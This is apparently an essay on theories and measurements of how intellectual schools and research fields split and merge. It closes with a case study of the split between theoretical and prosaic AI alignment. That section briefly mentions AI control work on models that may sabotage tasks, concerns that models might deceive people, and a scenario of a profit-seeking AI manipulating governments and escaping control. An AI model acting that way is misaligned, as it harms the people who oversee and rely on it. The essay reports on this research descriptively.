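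Abbott's cycle is also short. One generation writes unconventional work, the next writes textbooks and trains graduate students, and the ideas then become routine. Many of his groups would disappear too soon to count as schools under Collins's law. Their members would often keep their jobs, because American universities organise hiring by department and a department can outlast repeated changes in what its members believe.

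### How the number of competitors affects new foundings

Organisational ecologists study whole populations of organisations, such as all the newspapers in a country. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, explains their central idea, density dependence. The founders of a new kind of organisation have to persuade investors, recruits and suppliers that it makes sense. Each additional example makes this easier, though by less and less as people get used to the idea. Meanwhile, the number of possible pairs of competitors grows faster than the number of organisations. Foundings should therefore rise and then fall.

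One curve with this shape makes the founding rate proportional to

exp(aN − bN²)

Here N is the number of competing groups, not the effective number of schools. The constant a measures how much each group helps the next by making the type familiar, and b measures how much crowding hurts. The founding rate rises while a is larger than 2bN, so it peaks at N = a/(2b). If a is 0.4 and b is 0.04, the peak is at five groups, where the rate is 2.7 times the rate in an empty field. The rate is 1.9 times the empty-field rate with two or eight groups, equal to it with ten, and 0.4 times it with twelve. These constants are illustrative, chosen to put the peak within Collins's range, and don't come from data on schools.

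New groups still form after their number passes the peak, but less often, and the total settles when as many groups close as form.

In *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, Hannan and Freeman (1987) tested the idea on 479 foundings of American national labour unions between 1836 and 1985. They fitted a slightly different curve, N^α × exp(βN²), with α positive and β negative. The estimated founding rate peaked near 100 unions, at about twice the rate with 10. When the number of unions reached its maximum of 211 in 1954, the estimated rate had fallen to about its level with 20. The pattern persisted when they allowed for immigration, wages, business failures and other economic conditions.

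The number of unions levelled off about forty years before total membership began to grow explosively. Lamont asked whether larger fields have room for more schools, and among unions, at least, a huge increase in membership did not bring a matching increase in the number of organisations. Hannan and Freeman could not say what set the limit or whether it was national. Each industry may have had its own limit, in which case the national figure is only their sum. Collins has the same difficulty in deciding where one attention space ends and another begins.

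The study is less informative about splits. Hannan and Freeman left out unions that began as mergers or breakaway factions, such as the wool sorters who left the United Textile Workers in 1909, because these probably had different causes. Their results therefore apply to schools started by newcomers, not to those formed when pupils divide an existing school. They found that 270 unions merged or were absorbed and 203 disbanded. Collins, by contrast, expects most surplus schools to die out. But a failing union has members and funds that another union may want, while a failing school may have no pupils left.

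Collins and the ecologists differ most over nearly empty fields. Collins expects newcomers to get noticed most easily when there are few schools. The ecologists expect early founders to struggle because patrons and recruits don't yet recognise what they are offering. Collins does say that a field with one dominant position stagnates, but he attributes this to the lack of an opponent. To compare the two explanations, a historian could look at fields that already have two opposed schools but are still unfamiliar to patrons. Collins would expect a third school to appear quickly, while the ecologists would expect a delay.

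The two theories also differ over schools that start when the field is crowded. Carroll reports that organisations founded in crowded periods keep failing at higher rates, perhaps because they began with few resources. In Collins's account, Schopenhauer gained attention once the field became less crowded. If crowding also does lasting damage to schools, recoveries like his should be rare even when there is room for them.

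Critics of density dependence complain that ecologists infer the growth of familiarity from the shape of the curve when they should measure it. Carroll replies that it may be a long time before anyone can measure what people took for granted a century ago. The basic model also cannot explain a collapse like that of American car makers, whose number fell from almost 350 in about 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. In simulations of the model, the number rises and then stays level. This is a serious limitation for explaining how a field shrinks from many schools to a few.

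Historians of philosophy could still learn from the ecologists, who try to record every organisation from the start, including the failures that Collins's sources tend to omit. Carroll and Hannan found 2,149 American car makers between 1885 and 1981, and more than 3,000 other organised attempts that failed. If they had ignored firms making fewer than ten cars a year, they would have missed the early Buick and Packard companies.

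### Room for specialists at the edge

Carroll's theory of resource partitioning, which he first developed in 1985 from the history of newspapers, explains when small specialists can do well. One such specialist, a union in Hannan and Freeman's study, represented the skilled printers of currency and stock certificates. It never had more than 300 members, but it lasted from 1899 until at least 1985 because it had organised its entire trade.

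Resource partitioning theory starts with several large generalists competing for the centre of a market, where most of the customers are. Bigger organisations have lower costs, so they drive out the smaller generalists. The few that remain are very large and concentrate on what most customers want. This leaves people with unusual tastes at the edge of the market, and small specialists can survive by serving them. Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, say that under certain conditions the growing dominance of large firms improves the specialists' chances.

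American brewing is a well-known case. After decades of consolidation, the industry had only 43 brewers left in 1983, but by 1995 it had over 400. Of the 200 breweries that Carroll and Anand Swaminathan identified in late 1989, only 25 were mass producers. The rest were microbreweries and pubs that brewed their own beer.

The theory predicts that a field of schools can gain groups while attention becomes more concentrated. Suppose five broad schools each have 20 percent of the attention. Three of them fail, the other two grow to 45 percent each, and ten small groups appear with 1 percent each. The number of groups has risen from five to twelve, but the effective number of schools has fallen from 5 to about 2.5. Collins would expect the three failures and would expect the ten small groups to find few successors. Carroll would expect many of the small groups to last, if each had supporters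 the large schools did not serve.

Specialists from outside the field may form new groups, so a growing number of small groups is not by itself evidence that the old schools are splitting.

Researchers have extended the theory to political and social movements. AcaWiki's *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries* explains that movement organisations compete for participants and supporters much as firms compete for customers. Intellectual schools also need supporters, but the comparison with brewing is weaker because a large school doesn't obviously produce better arguments with less effort, whereas a large brewery makes beer more cheaply than a small one. A large school may have an advantage in running journals and training students, and the theory probably applies best where those things matter most.

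Brewing raises the boundary problem again. The economist Victor Tremblay objected that microbreweries and mass producers did not compete, because craft beer cost about twice as much as Budweiser and its drinkers were more likely to choose an import. If so, the newcomers had started a separate market. Carroll answered that all the brewers made the same basic product, and that by 1995 most of the mass producers were selling beers aimed at the microbreweries' customers. A historian who finds small groups at the edge of a field would likewise need to check whether the large schools ever respond to them.

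### Specialties as species

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists sometimes have to give up some of their beliefs in order to go on. By 1990 he thought he had given too little attention to how revolutions usually leave more specialties than there were before. He had long compared revolutions to mutations, and now he compared them to speciation, in which one population splits into two that no longer interbreed.

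Kuhn thinks different categories keep groups of scientists apart. Members of a specialty share a set of terms for the kinds of things they study, and no two kinds can overlap unless one includes the other, so no dog is also a cat. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the earth but not the sun or moon. An astronomer could not add the new kind of planet to the old list, because the two kinds overlapped and neither included the other. Astronomers could learn both systems, as people learn two languages, but they had to remember which one they were using.

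When researchers use different categories, they start to misunderstand one another because the same sentence can mean something different to each side. They get more done by talking to people who share their terms. In time the group that splits off acquires its own journals, professional society and university posts. Kuhn came to this view reluctantly. He thought that specialists needed these narrow vocabularies to solve harder problems, and that trying to unify knowledge might slow its growth.

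On Kuhn's account, a field would divide even if all its members had as many readers as they wanted. His theory also predicts that the two groups will lose interest in each other, whereas Collins expects former allies to become each other's main opponents. Kuhn's theory therefore fits specialties better than schools. Sartre and Camus, for instance, shared enough political language to argue publicly about Communism.

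Kuhn's view of mergers is the clearest challenge to Collins. Physical chemistry and molecular biology both began where two older fields overlapped. Each became a separate specialty that neither parent field absorbed, although many people at the time hailed them as reunifying the sciences. If Kuhn is right, an attempt to merge two fields will usually leave three, whereas Collins would expect fewer positions afterwards, at least when support is shrinking. Suárez's followers fit Kuhn's pattern, but Kuhn was writing about sciences, and Suárez's base was growing rather than shrinking.

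Kuhn's account is weak on the direction of cause. People who stop reading each other for another reason, such as a fight over posts, will also develop different vocabularies. Harvard's biologists, for example, fought largely over appointments. Patterns of collaboration alone might also separate two groups. McDowell (2025) also argues that incommensurability, Kuhn's term for the lack of a full translation between two sets of categories, is separate from the creation of new vocabularies when disciplines divide. Misunderstanding alone is therefore poor evidence that a new specialty has formed.

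A historian could check whether two groups began to use their main terms differently before or after they stopped citing each other. Kuhn warns that a division is hard to recognise until some time afterwards and perhaps impossible to date exactly, but rough dates might still be enough to show which change came first.

### Where the predictions differ

The theories also differ on what new evidence does. Collins thinks that schools outside the natural sciences can usually survive it by adjusting their doctrines. According to Abbott, researchers first use up the facts that suit a successful theory. Harder cases then force them to complicate it, and younger scholars return to the opposing side. Kuhn thinks the effect depends on whether the evidence fits the existing categories. Zoologists cannot just add an animal like the duck-billed platypus to their list of kinds, so they have to redesign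 part of the list.

The table's entries for Kuhn on funding, and for density dependence and resource partitioning on evidence, are inferences from how each mechanism works. Kuhn's address does not discuss funding, and the other two theories are not about evidence.

| Theory | When funding grows | When funding shrinks | When new evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention (Collins) | Successful schools split into rivals, especially if places are open. | Schools merge or die out. | Natural scientists settle the question and move on. Other schools adjust their doctrines and remain rivals. |
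| Recurring oppositions | The field divides into specialties that have little need to fight. | The winning side divides again along the line it won on. | Hard cases weaken the winning side, and the old opposition returns. |
| Density dependence | More groups form, until crowding slows new foundings. | Fewer groups form and more of them close. | Little changes unless the evidence attracts supporters or drives them away. |
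| Resource partitioning | If a few large schools take most of the money, specialists multiply at the edge. | Smaller general schools fail first. Specialists last if they keep their own supporters. | Specialists appear if the large schools neglect a topic that the evidence has opened up. |
| Speciation of fields | Research speeds up, so divisions may come sooner. | Separate fields stay separate, because their concepts still differ. | The field divides if the evidence does not fit its categories. Otherwise it stays together. |

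## Models and measurements of splitting and merging research fields

Research fields might also split and merge simply because people like to work with past collaborators. Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012) built a simulation on this idea in *Social Dynamics of Science*. The simulated researchers have no doctrines or rivals, but their disciplines still keep splitting and merging.

### How the simulation works

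The simulation starts with one author, one paper and one discipline, and each step adds a paper. The first of its three parameters, the newcomer rate, is the chance that that paper's first author is new to research. A newcomer teams up with an existing author picked at random. Otherwise, the first author is picked at random from the existing authors, so each of them has the same chance of starting a paper.

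Further co-authors come from a chain of acquaintances. At each person in the chain, the search for co-authors ends with a fixed probability, the stopping rate. Otherwise it moves to one of that person's past co-authors, favouring those who have written more papers with that person. If someone has written three papers with one colleague and one with another, a search that continues goes to the first colleague three times out of four. Everyone the search reaches becomes an author of the new paper.

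Sun and colleagues assume that co-authors learn from one another. A paper takes on all its authors' disciplines, and the discipline that most of them share becomes its main topic. Any author outside that discipline then joins it.

The third parameter, the checking rate, sets how often the simulation tests whether a discipline should split or two disciplines should merge. Both tests use *modularity*, which measures how much more often links fall inside groups than they would by chance. For a network divided into groups, modularity is

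Q = sum over the groups of [L/m − (D/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network and L is the number inside a group. D is the total number of links that the group's members have, counting a link once for each member it touches. A link between two authors counts several times if they have written several papers together.

Suppose two teams have three authors each. Every pair within a team has written one paper together, and one more paper links the two teams through one member of each. The network has seven links, three inside each team, and D is 7 for both teams. Each team contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is 0.36. With all six authors in one group, Q is 7/7 − (14/14)², which is 0. Q is higher with two groups, so the discipline splits.

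If all six authors have written with one another, there are 15 links. Dividing the authors into two groups of three leaves only three links inside each group. Each group contributes 3/15 − (15/30)², or −0.05, so Q is −0.1. Keeping all six in a single group gives a higher Q of 0, so two disciplines with this pattern of collaboration would merge.

A single group always scores 0, so a discipline splits whenever the program finds a division with a positive score. This can happen even when there are no teams. If six authors form a ring and each has written only with the neighbour on each side, cutting the ring into two groups of three scores 0.17. Merging is harder. In the example of the two teams, the score would fall below 0 only if the pair who link them wrote at least seven papers together, more than the two teams have written internally combined.

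In the simulation, the smaller group becomes a new discipline after a split and takes its papers with it. Two disciplines can merge only if they share at least one author.

### What the simulation reproduced

No public dataset linked authors, papers and disciplines, so Sun and colleagues used three datasets that each linked two of these. NanoBank links nanotechnology papers to their authors. In Scholarometer, users label authors with disciplines, and in Bibsonomy they label papers with topics. Sun and colleagues adjusted the parameters separately for each dataset and compared the averages.

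| Average | Dataset | Observed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | NanoBank | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Papers per author | NanoBank | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Authors per discipline | Scholarometer | 45 | 60 |
| Disciplines per author | Scholarometer | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Papers per discipline | Bibsonomy | 24 | 22 |
| Disciplines per paper | Bibsonomy | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The match on authors per paper is weak evidence for the model, because the stopping rate directly controls that number. The simulation also produced a few very large disciplines and many small ones, as in the data, which is stronger evidence because no single rule requires this pattern. The clearest mismatch is in the number of disciplines per author. Simulated authors join a discipline after one paper, so too many of them become interdisciplinary. Sun and colleagues say that requiring more papers for membership could correct this but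 would add another parameter.

The fitted checking rate was 0.01 for Scholarometer and 0.50 for Bibsonomy. This fifty-fold difference is hard to interpret as a difference in how often disciplines split. The labels are probably part of the reason, since Bibsonomy has about 44,000 of them for 290,000 papers, and very few can refer to what Collins would call a school. The comparison also covers only counts, such as how many authors a discipline has or how many papers an author writes. Sun and colleagues did not check whether real disciplines split or merged when the simulation predicted they would.

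### Splits without a shortage of places

The simulation doesn't limit how many disciplines people can notice. Whether a discipline splits depends on who has written with whom inside it, not on how many other disciplines exist. Splits and mergers alone are therefore not evidence for Collins. To support him, a historian would have to show that splits and mergers depend on how crowded the field is.

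The simulation also omits what Collins considers the most common fate of surplus schools, running out of recruits. Nobody in it retires, so disciplines disappear only by merging.

The model checks for a split in one randomly chosen discipline at a time. With ten disciplines, it checks each one half as often as with five, so splits per discipline per year could fall as the number of disciplines rises. Anyone measuring crowding could mistake this fall for an effect of crowding, when it happens because each discipline publishes a smaller share of the total. Comparing splits with a discipline's own output would remove most of this error.

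Other simulations also produce splits and mergers without a contest for attention. *Social Dynamics of Science* relies on friendship, while a model in *Mathematical models for chemotaxis and their applications in self-organisation phenomena* (2018) relies on curiosity. This model adapts equations for cells that move towards a chemical, replacing the cells with academics who move towards unsolved problems along a line of topics. The academics stay evenly spread if they respond weakly to the problems, but if they respond more strongly they form groups, some of which merge, split or drift to new topics.

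### Tracing fields through their vocabulary

Chavalarias and Cointet (2009), in *The Reconstruction of Science Phylogeny*, used published papers rather than simulations to try to recover the family trees of research fields. They took 834 terms from biological and medical research related to networks and recorded which ones appeared together in abstracts from 1987 to 2007. For each four-year period, they treated a set of closely related terms as a field. One such set might include "cancer", "DNA damage" and "apoptosis" (programmed cell death).

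Chavalarias and Cointet find a field's ancestors by comparing its terms with those of each field in the previous period, and with those of combinations of these fields. They score each comparison by dividing the number of shared terms by the number of distinct terms across both sets. The earlier field or combination with the highest score becomes the parent if its score passes a minimum.

For example, suppose a new field has six terms. Two come from an old field of three terms, three come from another old field of four, and one is new. The score is 2/7, or 0.29, for the first old field and 3/7, or 0.43, for the second. Together the old fields have seven terms, and the new field shares five of them. Their combined score is therefore 5/8, or 0.63, and the method records a merger. If the method traces the terms of two new fields to the same old field, it records a split.

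The resulting network had 7,759 nodes. A field that lasted through several periods has a node in each, so there were fewer separate fields than nodes. Of the fields, 44 percent had exactly one successor and almost 14 percent had three or more. Young branches split the most, while older ones tended to continue in a single line. The fields whose terms were most strongly linked to one another had one successor on average.

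In cancer research, work on DNA and work on how tumours grow both branched repeatedly, and the two areas had begun to interact more in the last years of the data. Work on tumours and the immune system continued in nearly straight lines.

Collins would expect a young field to branch often if it has room for more competing positions. But a new subject also has more obvious questions that nobody has tried to answer, and researchers would spread out to answer them even if everyone had plenty of readers. Chavalarias and Cointet did not measure how many competing positions each field contained, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

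Vocabulary is also a poor way to identify rival schools. In Collins's account, the bitterest rivals are intellectually close and use much the same words. This method would probably have grouped Sartre and Camus into one field, and it could split a single group into two if the group renamed its favourite concepts.

The number of branches also depends partly on the researcher's choices. In a later version of the method, Lobbé, Delanoë and Chavalarias (2021) compare the minimum score to a rising sea level. At zero, all the fields form one continent. As the minimum rises, weak links disappear and the continent breaks into islands. The researcher also uses a separate setting to choose, by judgement, whether to favour one large branch or many small ones. In the 2009 study, the difference between young and old branches held over a fairly wide range of minimum scores, so it is more trustworthy than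 any count of branches.

### Collaboration, citation and the number of groups

Researchers who never write together may still cite the same work. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the co-authorship network has 204 authors in many small groups, most of them unconnected to one another. The citation network has 6,592 authors in 21 communities, including three large clusters with fairly distinct intellectual traditions. These three clusters could fit Collins's range of three to six schools, but the 21 communities and the many co-authorship groups are too numerous.

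After choosing one kind of link, a historian still has to choose the level at which to count groups. In research on social networks, *Scale-free identity* (2024) finds overlapping groups of authors inside larger overlapping groups. The historian could count at any of these levels, but would need to pick one before looking at which groups survived.

Co-authorship can also make a field's schools look merged when their members have only got to know one another. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, studied 50 topics in condensed matter physics. In 22 of them, scattered teams joined into a loose chain and then into one dense network. Other topics stopped at the loose chain or never formed a large network. Collaboration seems to grow this way commonly as a topic matures, and it doesn't require anyone to give up a position. Co-authorship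 between AI safety and AI ethics therefore doesn't by itself show that the two have merged.

In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (August 2026), Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida found that modularity decreased as each of the three research areas they studied emerged. This complicates the idea that new fields begin by splitting off, since Sun and colleagues took the birth of a discipline to be an increase in modularity. Nakajima and colleagues linked two earlier works whenever a later paper cited both. In superstring theory, modularity fell sharply in the mid-1980s, when a breakthrough connected particle physics, gravity and field theory.

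Both findings could be true, because people who write together can form a separate group while citing a wider range of earlier work. In machine learning on graphs, the third area, modularity fell from 2016 to 2021 and then rose through 2024. Nakajima and colleagues interpret the rise as a new division following the earlier integration. Collins would predict that a successful field comes together and then divides. Specialisation would produce the same pattern, though, and modularity doesn't distinguish rivals from specialists who have stopped reading each other.

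Their remaining case is research on networks in which three or more things interact at once. Modularity fell from 0.82 for papers before 2020 to 0.55 for those from 2020 onwards. The main drop occurred in one three-year window, and only about a fifth of it remained when Nakajima and colleagues excluded samples containing one review article that cited work from physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience. A single publication can bring several traditions together, as Suárez's treatise did, but later citations are needed to show whether anyone else combined them.

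Some research traditions in a field can converge while others separate. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) follows 78 pairs of traditions in a collection of management papers, comparing their references and topics. It classes 19 pairs as converging and 24 as drifting apart, with the rest consolidating, diverging, changing only in their references or not changing. A single measure for the whole field could have stayed level despite these changes. The study covers most pairs for only two periods. It also lacks records of academic posts and funding, so it can't show whether the converging traditions were the weaker ones.

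### Attention in very large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the best large-scale evidence for limited attention. It analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. As a field publishes more papers each year, its citations go increasingly to papers that are already highly cited.

In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The share received by the least-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent. The ranking of the most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Across all fields, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was 0.25 with 1,000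 new papers a year and 0.74 with 100,000.

Chu and Evans propose that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors present their ideas as additions to those papers. They also suggest that new ideas interfere with one another. In a small field, a good paper can gain readers slowly as people find it in other papers' references, but in a large one, more new papers arrive before it has spread. Papers from 1980 that reached the top 0.1 percent took a median of nine years to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than a year in the largest fields. A slow rise like Schopenhauer's would be unusual in a field that large.

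These results bear on Lamont's question about whether larger fields have more places. They suggest that growth makes it harder for newcomers to get wide attention, even though there are more readers. Veteran researchers also cited famous papers more often as their fields grew, so the change isn't only due to new generations with different training.

However, attention could concentrate on a few papers while the number of schools stayed the same or even grew, because rival schools can cite the same paper. The most-cited article in molecular biology since 1982, for example, describes a way to measure protein that researchers on both sides of any theoretical dispute can use. Chu and Evans also studied whole fields and large subfields, and they note that progress may now happen at a lower level, where most schools would be.

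A field's age is another possible explanation. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans suggest that a young field may try many approaches until it finds a productive one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, the famous papers would cause the field's growth. Field size still had an effect when they allowed for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out this explanation.

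In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) study how one idea replaces another. They mention Collins's law of small numbers but say that theories of this kind are hard to test. They measured disruption in 41 million papers, meaning the extent to which later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Disruptive papers tended to be on the same topic as the most-cited work in their reference lists. For instance, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's rival model from the same year. Papers that combined distant subjects more often extended the ideas they used.

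This supports Collins's view that a close neighbour is a greater threat than a distant opponent, at least for scientific papers. It doesn't show how many neighbours can survive together, since one idea can replace another in a field with any number of schools.

A shortage of new ideas probably does not keep the number of schools low. *Filling holes in science draws collective attention* (2026) maps gaps between concepts, which researchers fill by combining them. Researchers had filled 73.5 percent of the simplest gaps but only 0.2 percent of the most complex ones. However, an unfilled gap is not the same as an open place in Collins's sense, because a newcomer who finds an untried combination may still get no reply.

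### Families of architects and doctoral students

Collins also applied his ideas about networks to modernist architects. He and a colleague argue that eminence spreads in both directions between teachers and pupils. Peter Behrens's young assistants in Berlin gained from working for him, and his reputation grew when several of them, including Walter Gropius, became famous. A major change of style needs a close group that promotes it for decades, and commissions to keep the group working. The German modernists' commissions came from an electrical company before the First World War and from public housing projects in the 1920s.

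The argument about pupils strengthens Lundberg's objection to the Greek charts. If famous pupils make their teachers look greater, a link between two eminent people doesn't show which of them benefited. Strong links also weren't essential, since 28 of the 120 architects in the study had none to the rest of the network. One of the 28 was Gerrit Rietveld, who designed one of the best-known modernist houses. The study explains individual success and doesn't test whether there was a limit on the number of schools.

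*Sibling Rivalry in Ivory Tower*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, provides evidence about crowding within a single academic family and covers more than a million American doctorates. An adviser's later students did less well than earlier ones and specialised in narrower topics, although advisers gave them all similar resources. The paper attributes the narrower topics to pressure to differ from fellow students.

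That pressure is close to what Collins describes, but it seems to lead more to specialisation than to rebellion. Later students also got less intellectual stimulation from mature scholars, which could partly explain their weaker careers even without competition for places.

### Designing a direct test

None of these studies compares the fate of similar schools in crowded and sparse fields. A direct test would need four records from each field, made without knowledge of which schools survived:

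- who trained whom, and which position each person defended
- how often each school's opponents replied to it
- the posts, grants and students that each school had
- whether the school later split, merged, died out or became a specialty

Replies from opponents matter because a school's own members can cite one another indefinitely. These replies would also give the shares of attention needed to calculate the effective number of schools. Text analysis could help sort positions, but people who know the field should check the results because neighbouring rival schools share so much vocabulary.

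An existing study provides a useful model for the statistics. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) estimates the chance that a subfield will suddenly lose much of its attention, using what was known about it a year earlier. It allows for age, size, growth, retracted papers and the unexpected deaths of leading scientists. When a subfield's ideas spread to a narrower range of people, from one standard deviation above the average to one below, the odds of a collapse rose by 74 percent. A historian could use the same approach for schools:

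log odds of failure = a + b × (number of contending schools) + c × (material support) + other factors

If crowding matters, b should be positive. Suppose b is 0.2 and a school in a field of four schools has a 10 percent chance of failing in the next decade. A school with the same support in a field of ten would have a 27 percent chance. In a second equation that predicts splits and controls for each school's size and output, b should be negative.

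A positive b would not be enough to confirm Collins's law, because organisational ecologists also expect more failures in crowded populations. Collins's upper limit implies that failures should increase sharply above about six schools, whereas the ecologists' curve changes gradually, so the historian should fit both. If attention is the cause, surplus schools should also lose replies from their opponents before they lose recruits, whereas losing posts first would make money the more likely explanation.

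Some people may also be drawn to a school for reasons unrelated to competition for attention. *Differences in psychologists cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (2025) links psychologists' positions in scientific disputes to differences in how they think. If people with different habits of thought continue to enter a field, opposing schools might keep recruiting even when the field is crowded.

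The simulation in *Social Dynamics of Science* could serve as a baseline. A historian could fit it to the collaborations in a real field and compare how often the real and simulated groups split as the number of groups grew. If the real groups split much less often when the field was crowded, something the simulation leaves out must be making splits less likely, possibly limited attention or limited funding.

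To have a good chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30 and 50 percent, a historian running such a test would need about 90 schools in crowded fields and 90 in sparse ones. If each crowded field has eight schools and each sparse one has four, that requires about 34 fields, and more if schools in the same field tend to fail together.

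## The split between theoretical and prosaic alignment work

AI alignment is one young field, so it can't provide a test on that scale, but it does offer evidence that historians of Athens lack. Nearly all its founders are alive, they published their arguments with dates, and many still answer their critics online. We can therefore follow one split step by step and ask whether competition for attention explains it. The obvious alternative is that the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, changed what researchers believed.

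### Whether the camps are schools

The 2025 Shallow Review, an annual survey by Arb Research, is the most useful overview of the field. It divides technical safety work into agendas and, for many of them, records who is involved and how hard a version of the problem they plan for. The survey is a rough guide, because its compilers spent only about two hours on each agenda. Five of its entries show how the camps differ.

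| Agenda | What researchers do | Approach | Case they plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a trained model by rewarding better output | Engineering | Average |
| AI control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to sabotage it | Engineering and behavioural | Worst |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge the answer | Engineering and cognitive | Worst |
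| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a network has learned | Cognitive | Worst |
| Agent foundations | Give ideas such as agency and optimisation a precise mathematical form | Cognitive | Worst |

Iterative alignment is the clearest example of prosaic work, and agent foundations is the core of the theoretical camp. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that models won't easily deceive people at the first attempt. Agent foundations researchers plan for a world where such assumptions fail, but so do people working on AI control and debate, who also run experiments on existing models. The camps therefore differ more clearly in method than in how much danger they prepare for.

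Alignment researchers often belong to several groups, whereas a Stoic could not also be an Epicurean. The survey lists Joar Skalse under three agendas, and Leo Gao of OpenAI under both reverse engineering and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. These overlaps tend to be between similar kinds of work, so they don't show that many people do both agent foundations and iterative alignment.

Employers separate the camps more sharply. Most of the large AI companies have teams working on iterative alignment, and Arb Research estimates that these teams have the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff in total. Charitable funders are less partisan. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports several different agendas and also paid for the survey.

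It will be unclear whether either camp recruits successors in Collins's sense until its founders stop working, but there are certainly followers. In the long online discussion that followed *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay on the history of the split, one commenter complained that many junior researchers had taken up AI control because Redwood Research worked on it, without understanding Redwood's reasons.

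The strictest boundary in the same discussion depends on a person's employer and has little to do with doctrine, though it resembles the exclusion one would expect between schools. One commenter deliberately avoids being close to anyone who works at an AI company, but speaks warmly of agent foundations researchers. Another says that having worked at an AI company seriously damages a person's reputation in the commenter's own circle.

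"Camp" is therefore the safer word. The theoretical and prosaic camps hold distinct positions and criticise each other, but their members can move between them, as the founder of prosaic alignment has done twice.

### A third position in 2016

Ngo gives the fullest account of how the split began. He joined the AI companies DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he now does agent foundations research, so he knows both sides but has taken the theoretical one.

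Agent foundations developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI described the field's method as looking for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were much easier. For example, a researcher might assume unlimited computing power and ask how a machine should reason about a world that contains it. An answer wouldn't depend on how the machine was built.

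According to Ngo, Paul Christiano was active from 2010 on LessWrong, the forum where many of MIRI's supporters met, and wrote several agent foundations papers. In November 2016 he argued that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this prosaic AGI and put its chance at more than 10 percent.

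He argued that developers would probably train such a system by reinforcement learning, which rewards a machine for raising a score that a program can calculate. They could reward it for a company's profit, but nobody knew how to calculate a score for what people want. A very capable profit-seeking system might outcompete human firms, manipulate governments and escape its shareholders' control. Researchers wouldn't learn how to prevent this by building the system, because by assumption building it would require no new ideas. In his view, researchers in 2016 were therefore in almost as good a position to work on the problem as they would ever be.

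Ngo points out that Christiano was arguing against two camps. The first held that nobody could do useful work until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that prosaic AGI might already show them. The second camp, strongest at MIRI, held that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people had to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every possible solution, and that nobody had an argument nearly that strong. If the problem was insoluble, proving it would help persuade developers to choose another path.

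This resembles what Collins expects when two positions have set the terms of a dispute. Both camps believed that little could be done yet about aligning ordinary machine learning. Christiano became known for rejecting that belief, much as Arcesilaus rejected what the dogmatists of Athens took for granted. Christiano was also an insider, like most of Collins's rebels.

A modest change of belief explains the same step just as well. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a one-in-ten chance has a good reason to work on aligning it, even if MIRI is right in the other nine cases. MIRI's own researchers were moving in the same direction. Taylor and colleagues (2016) cited Christiano in a MIRI agenda with eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. A MIRI talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, called it plausible that future AGI would have much in common with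 existing machine learning. A school defending its position against a dissenter would have more reason to reject his premise than to start a project based on it.

The agreement was limited because Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work for far more capable systems. They called it unsatisfactory to rely on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. This demand later separated MIRI from most prosaic work more than any forecast about machine learning did.

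The prosaic camp also drew on people who had never belonged to MIRI's circle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.), published in June 2016, presented five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects. Its six authors, including Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and none listed MIRI as an employer. Ngo describes the lead author, Dario Amodei, as new to the alignment field at the time. Only part of the camp came from a split, because Christiano, a defector, had joined newcomers from the much larger field of machine learning.

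### New jobs and three similar proposals

Ngo dates the shift to about the time that OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in alignment. A new material base therefore appeared at about the same time as a new position, which fits Collins's theory. Christiano's own career fits it less well. Filan (2021) says he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. He made his argument before he took the job, just as the German Idealists quarreled before the University of Berlin existed. OpenAI already existed when he made it, so he may have expected the job, but he didn't need a company post to be heard.

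Some of the new funding was also open to unconventional work. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for funding proposals, Christiano asked for work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. He expected to support topics outside the usual approaches of machine learning, or researchers with unusual backgrounds. He also warned applicants that he was biased towards subjects he considered important. Through such a bias, a funder's views can shape a small field without anyone intending it.

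By about 2018 the prosaic camp had three proposals for *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

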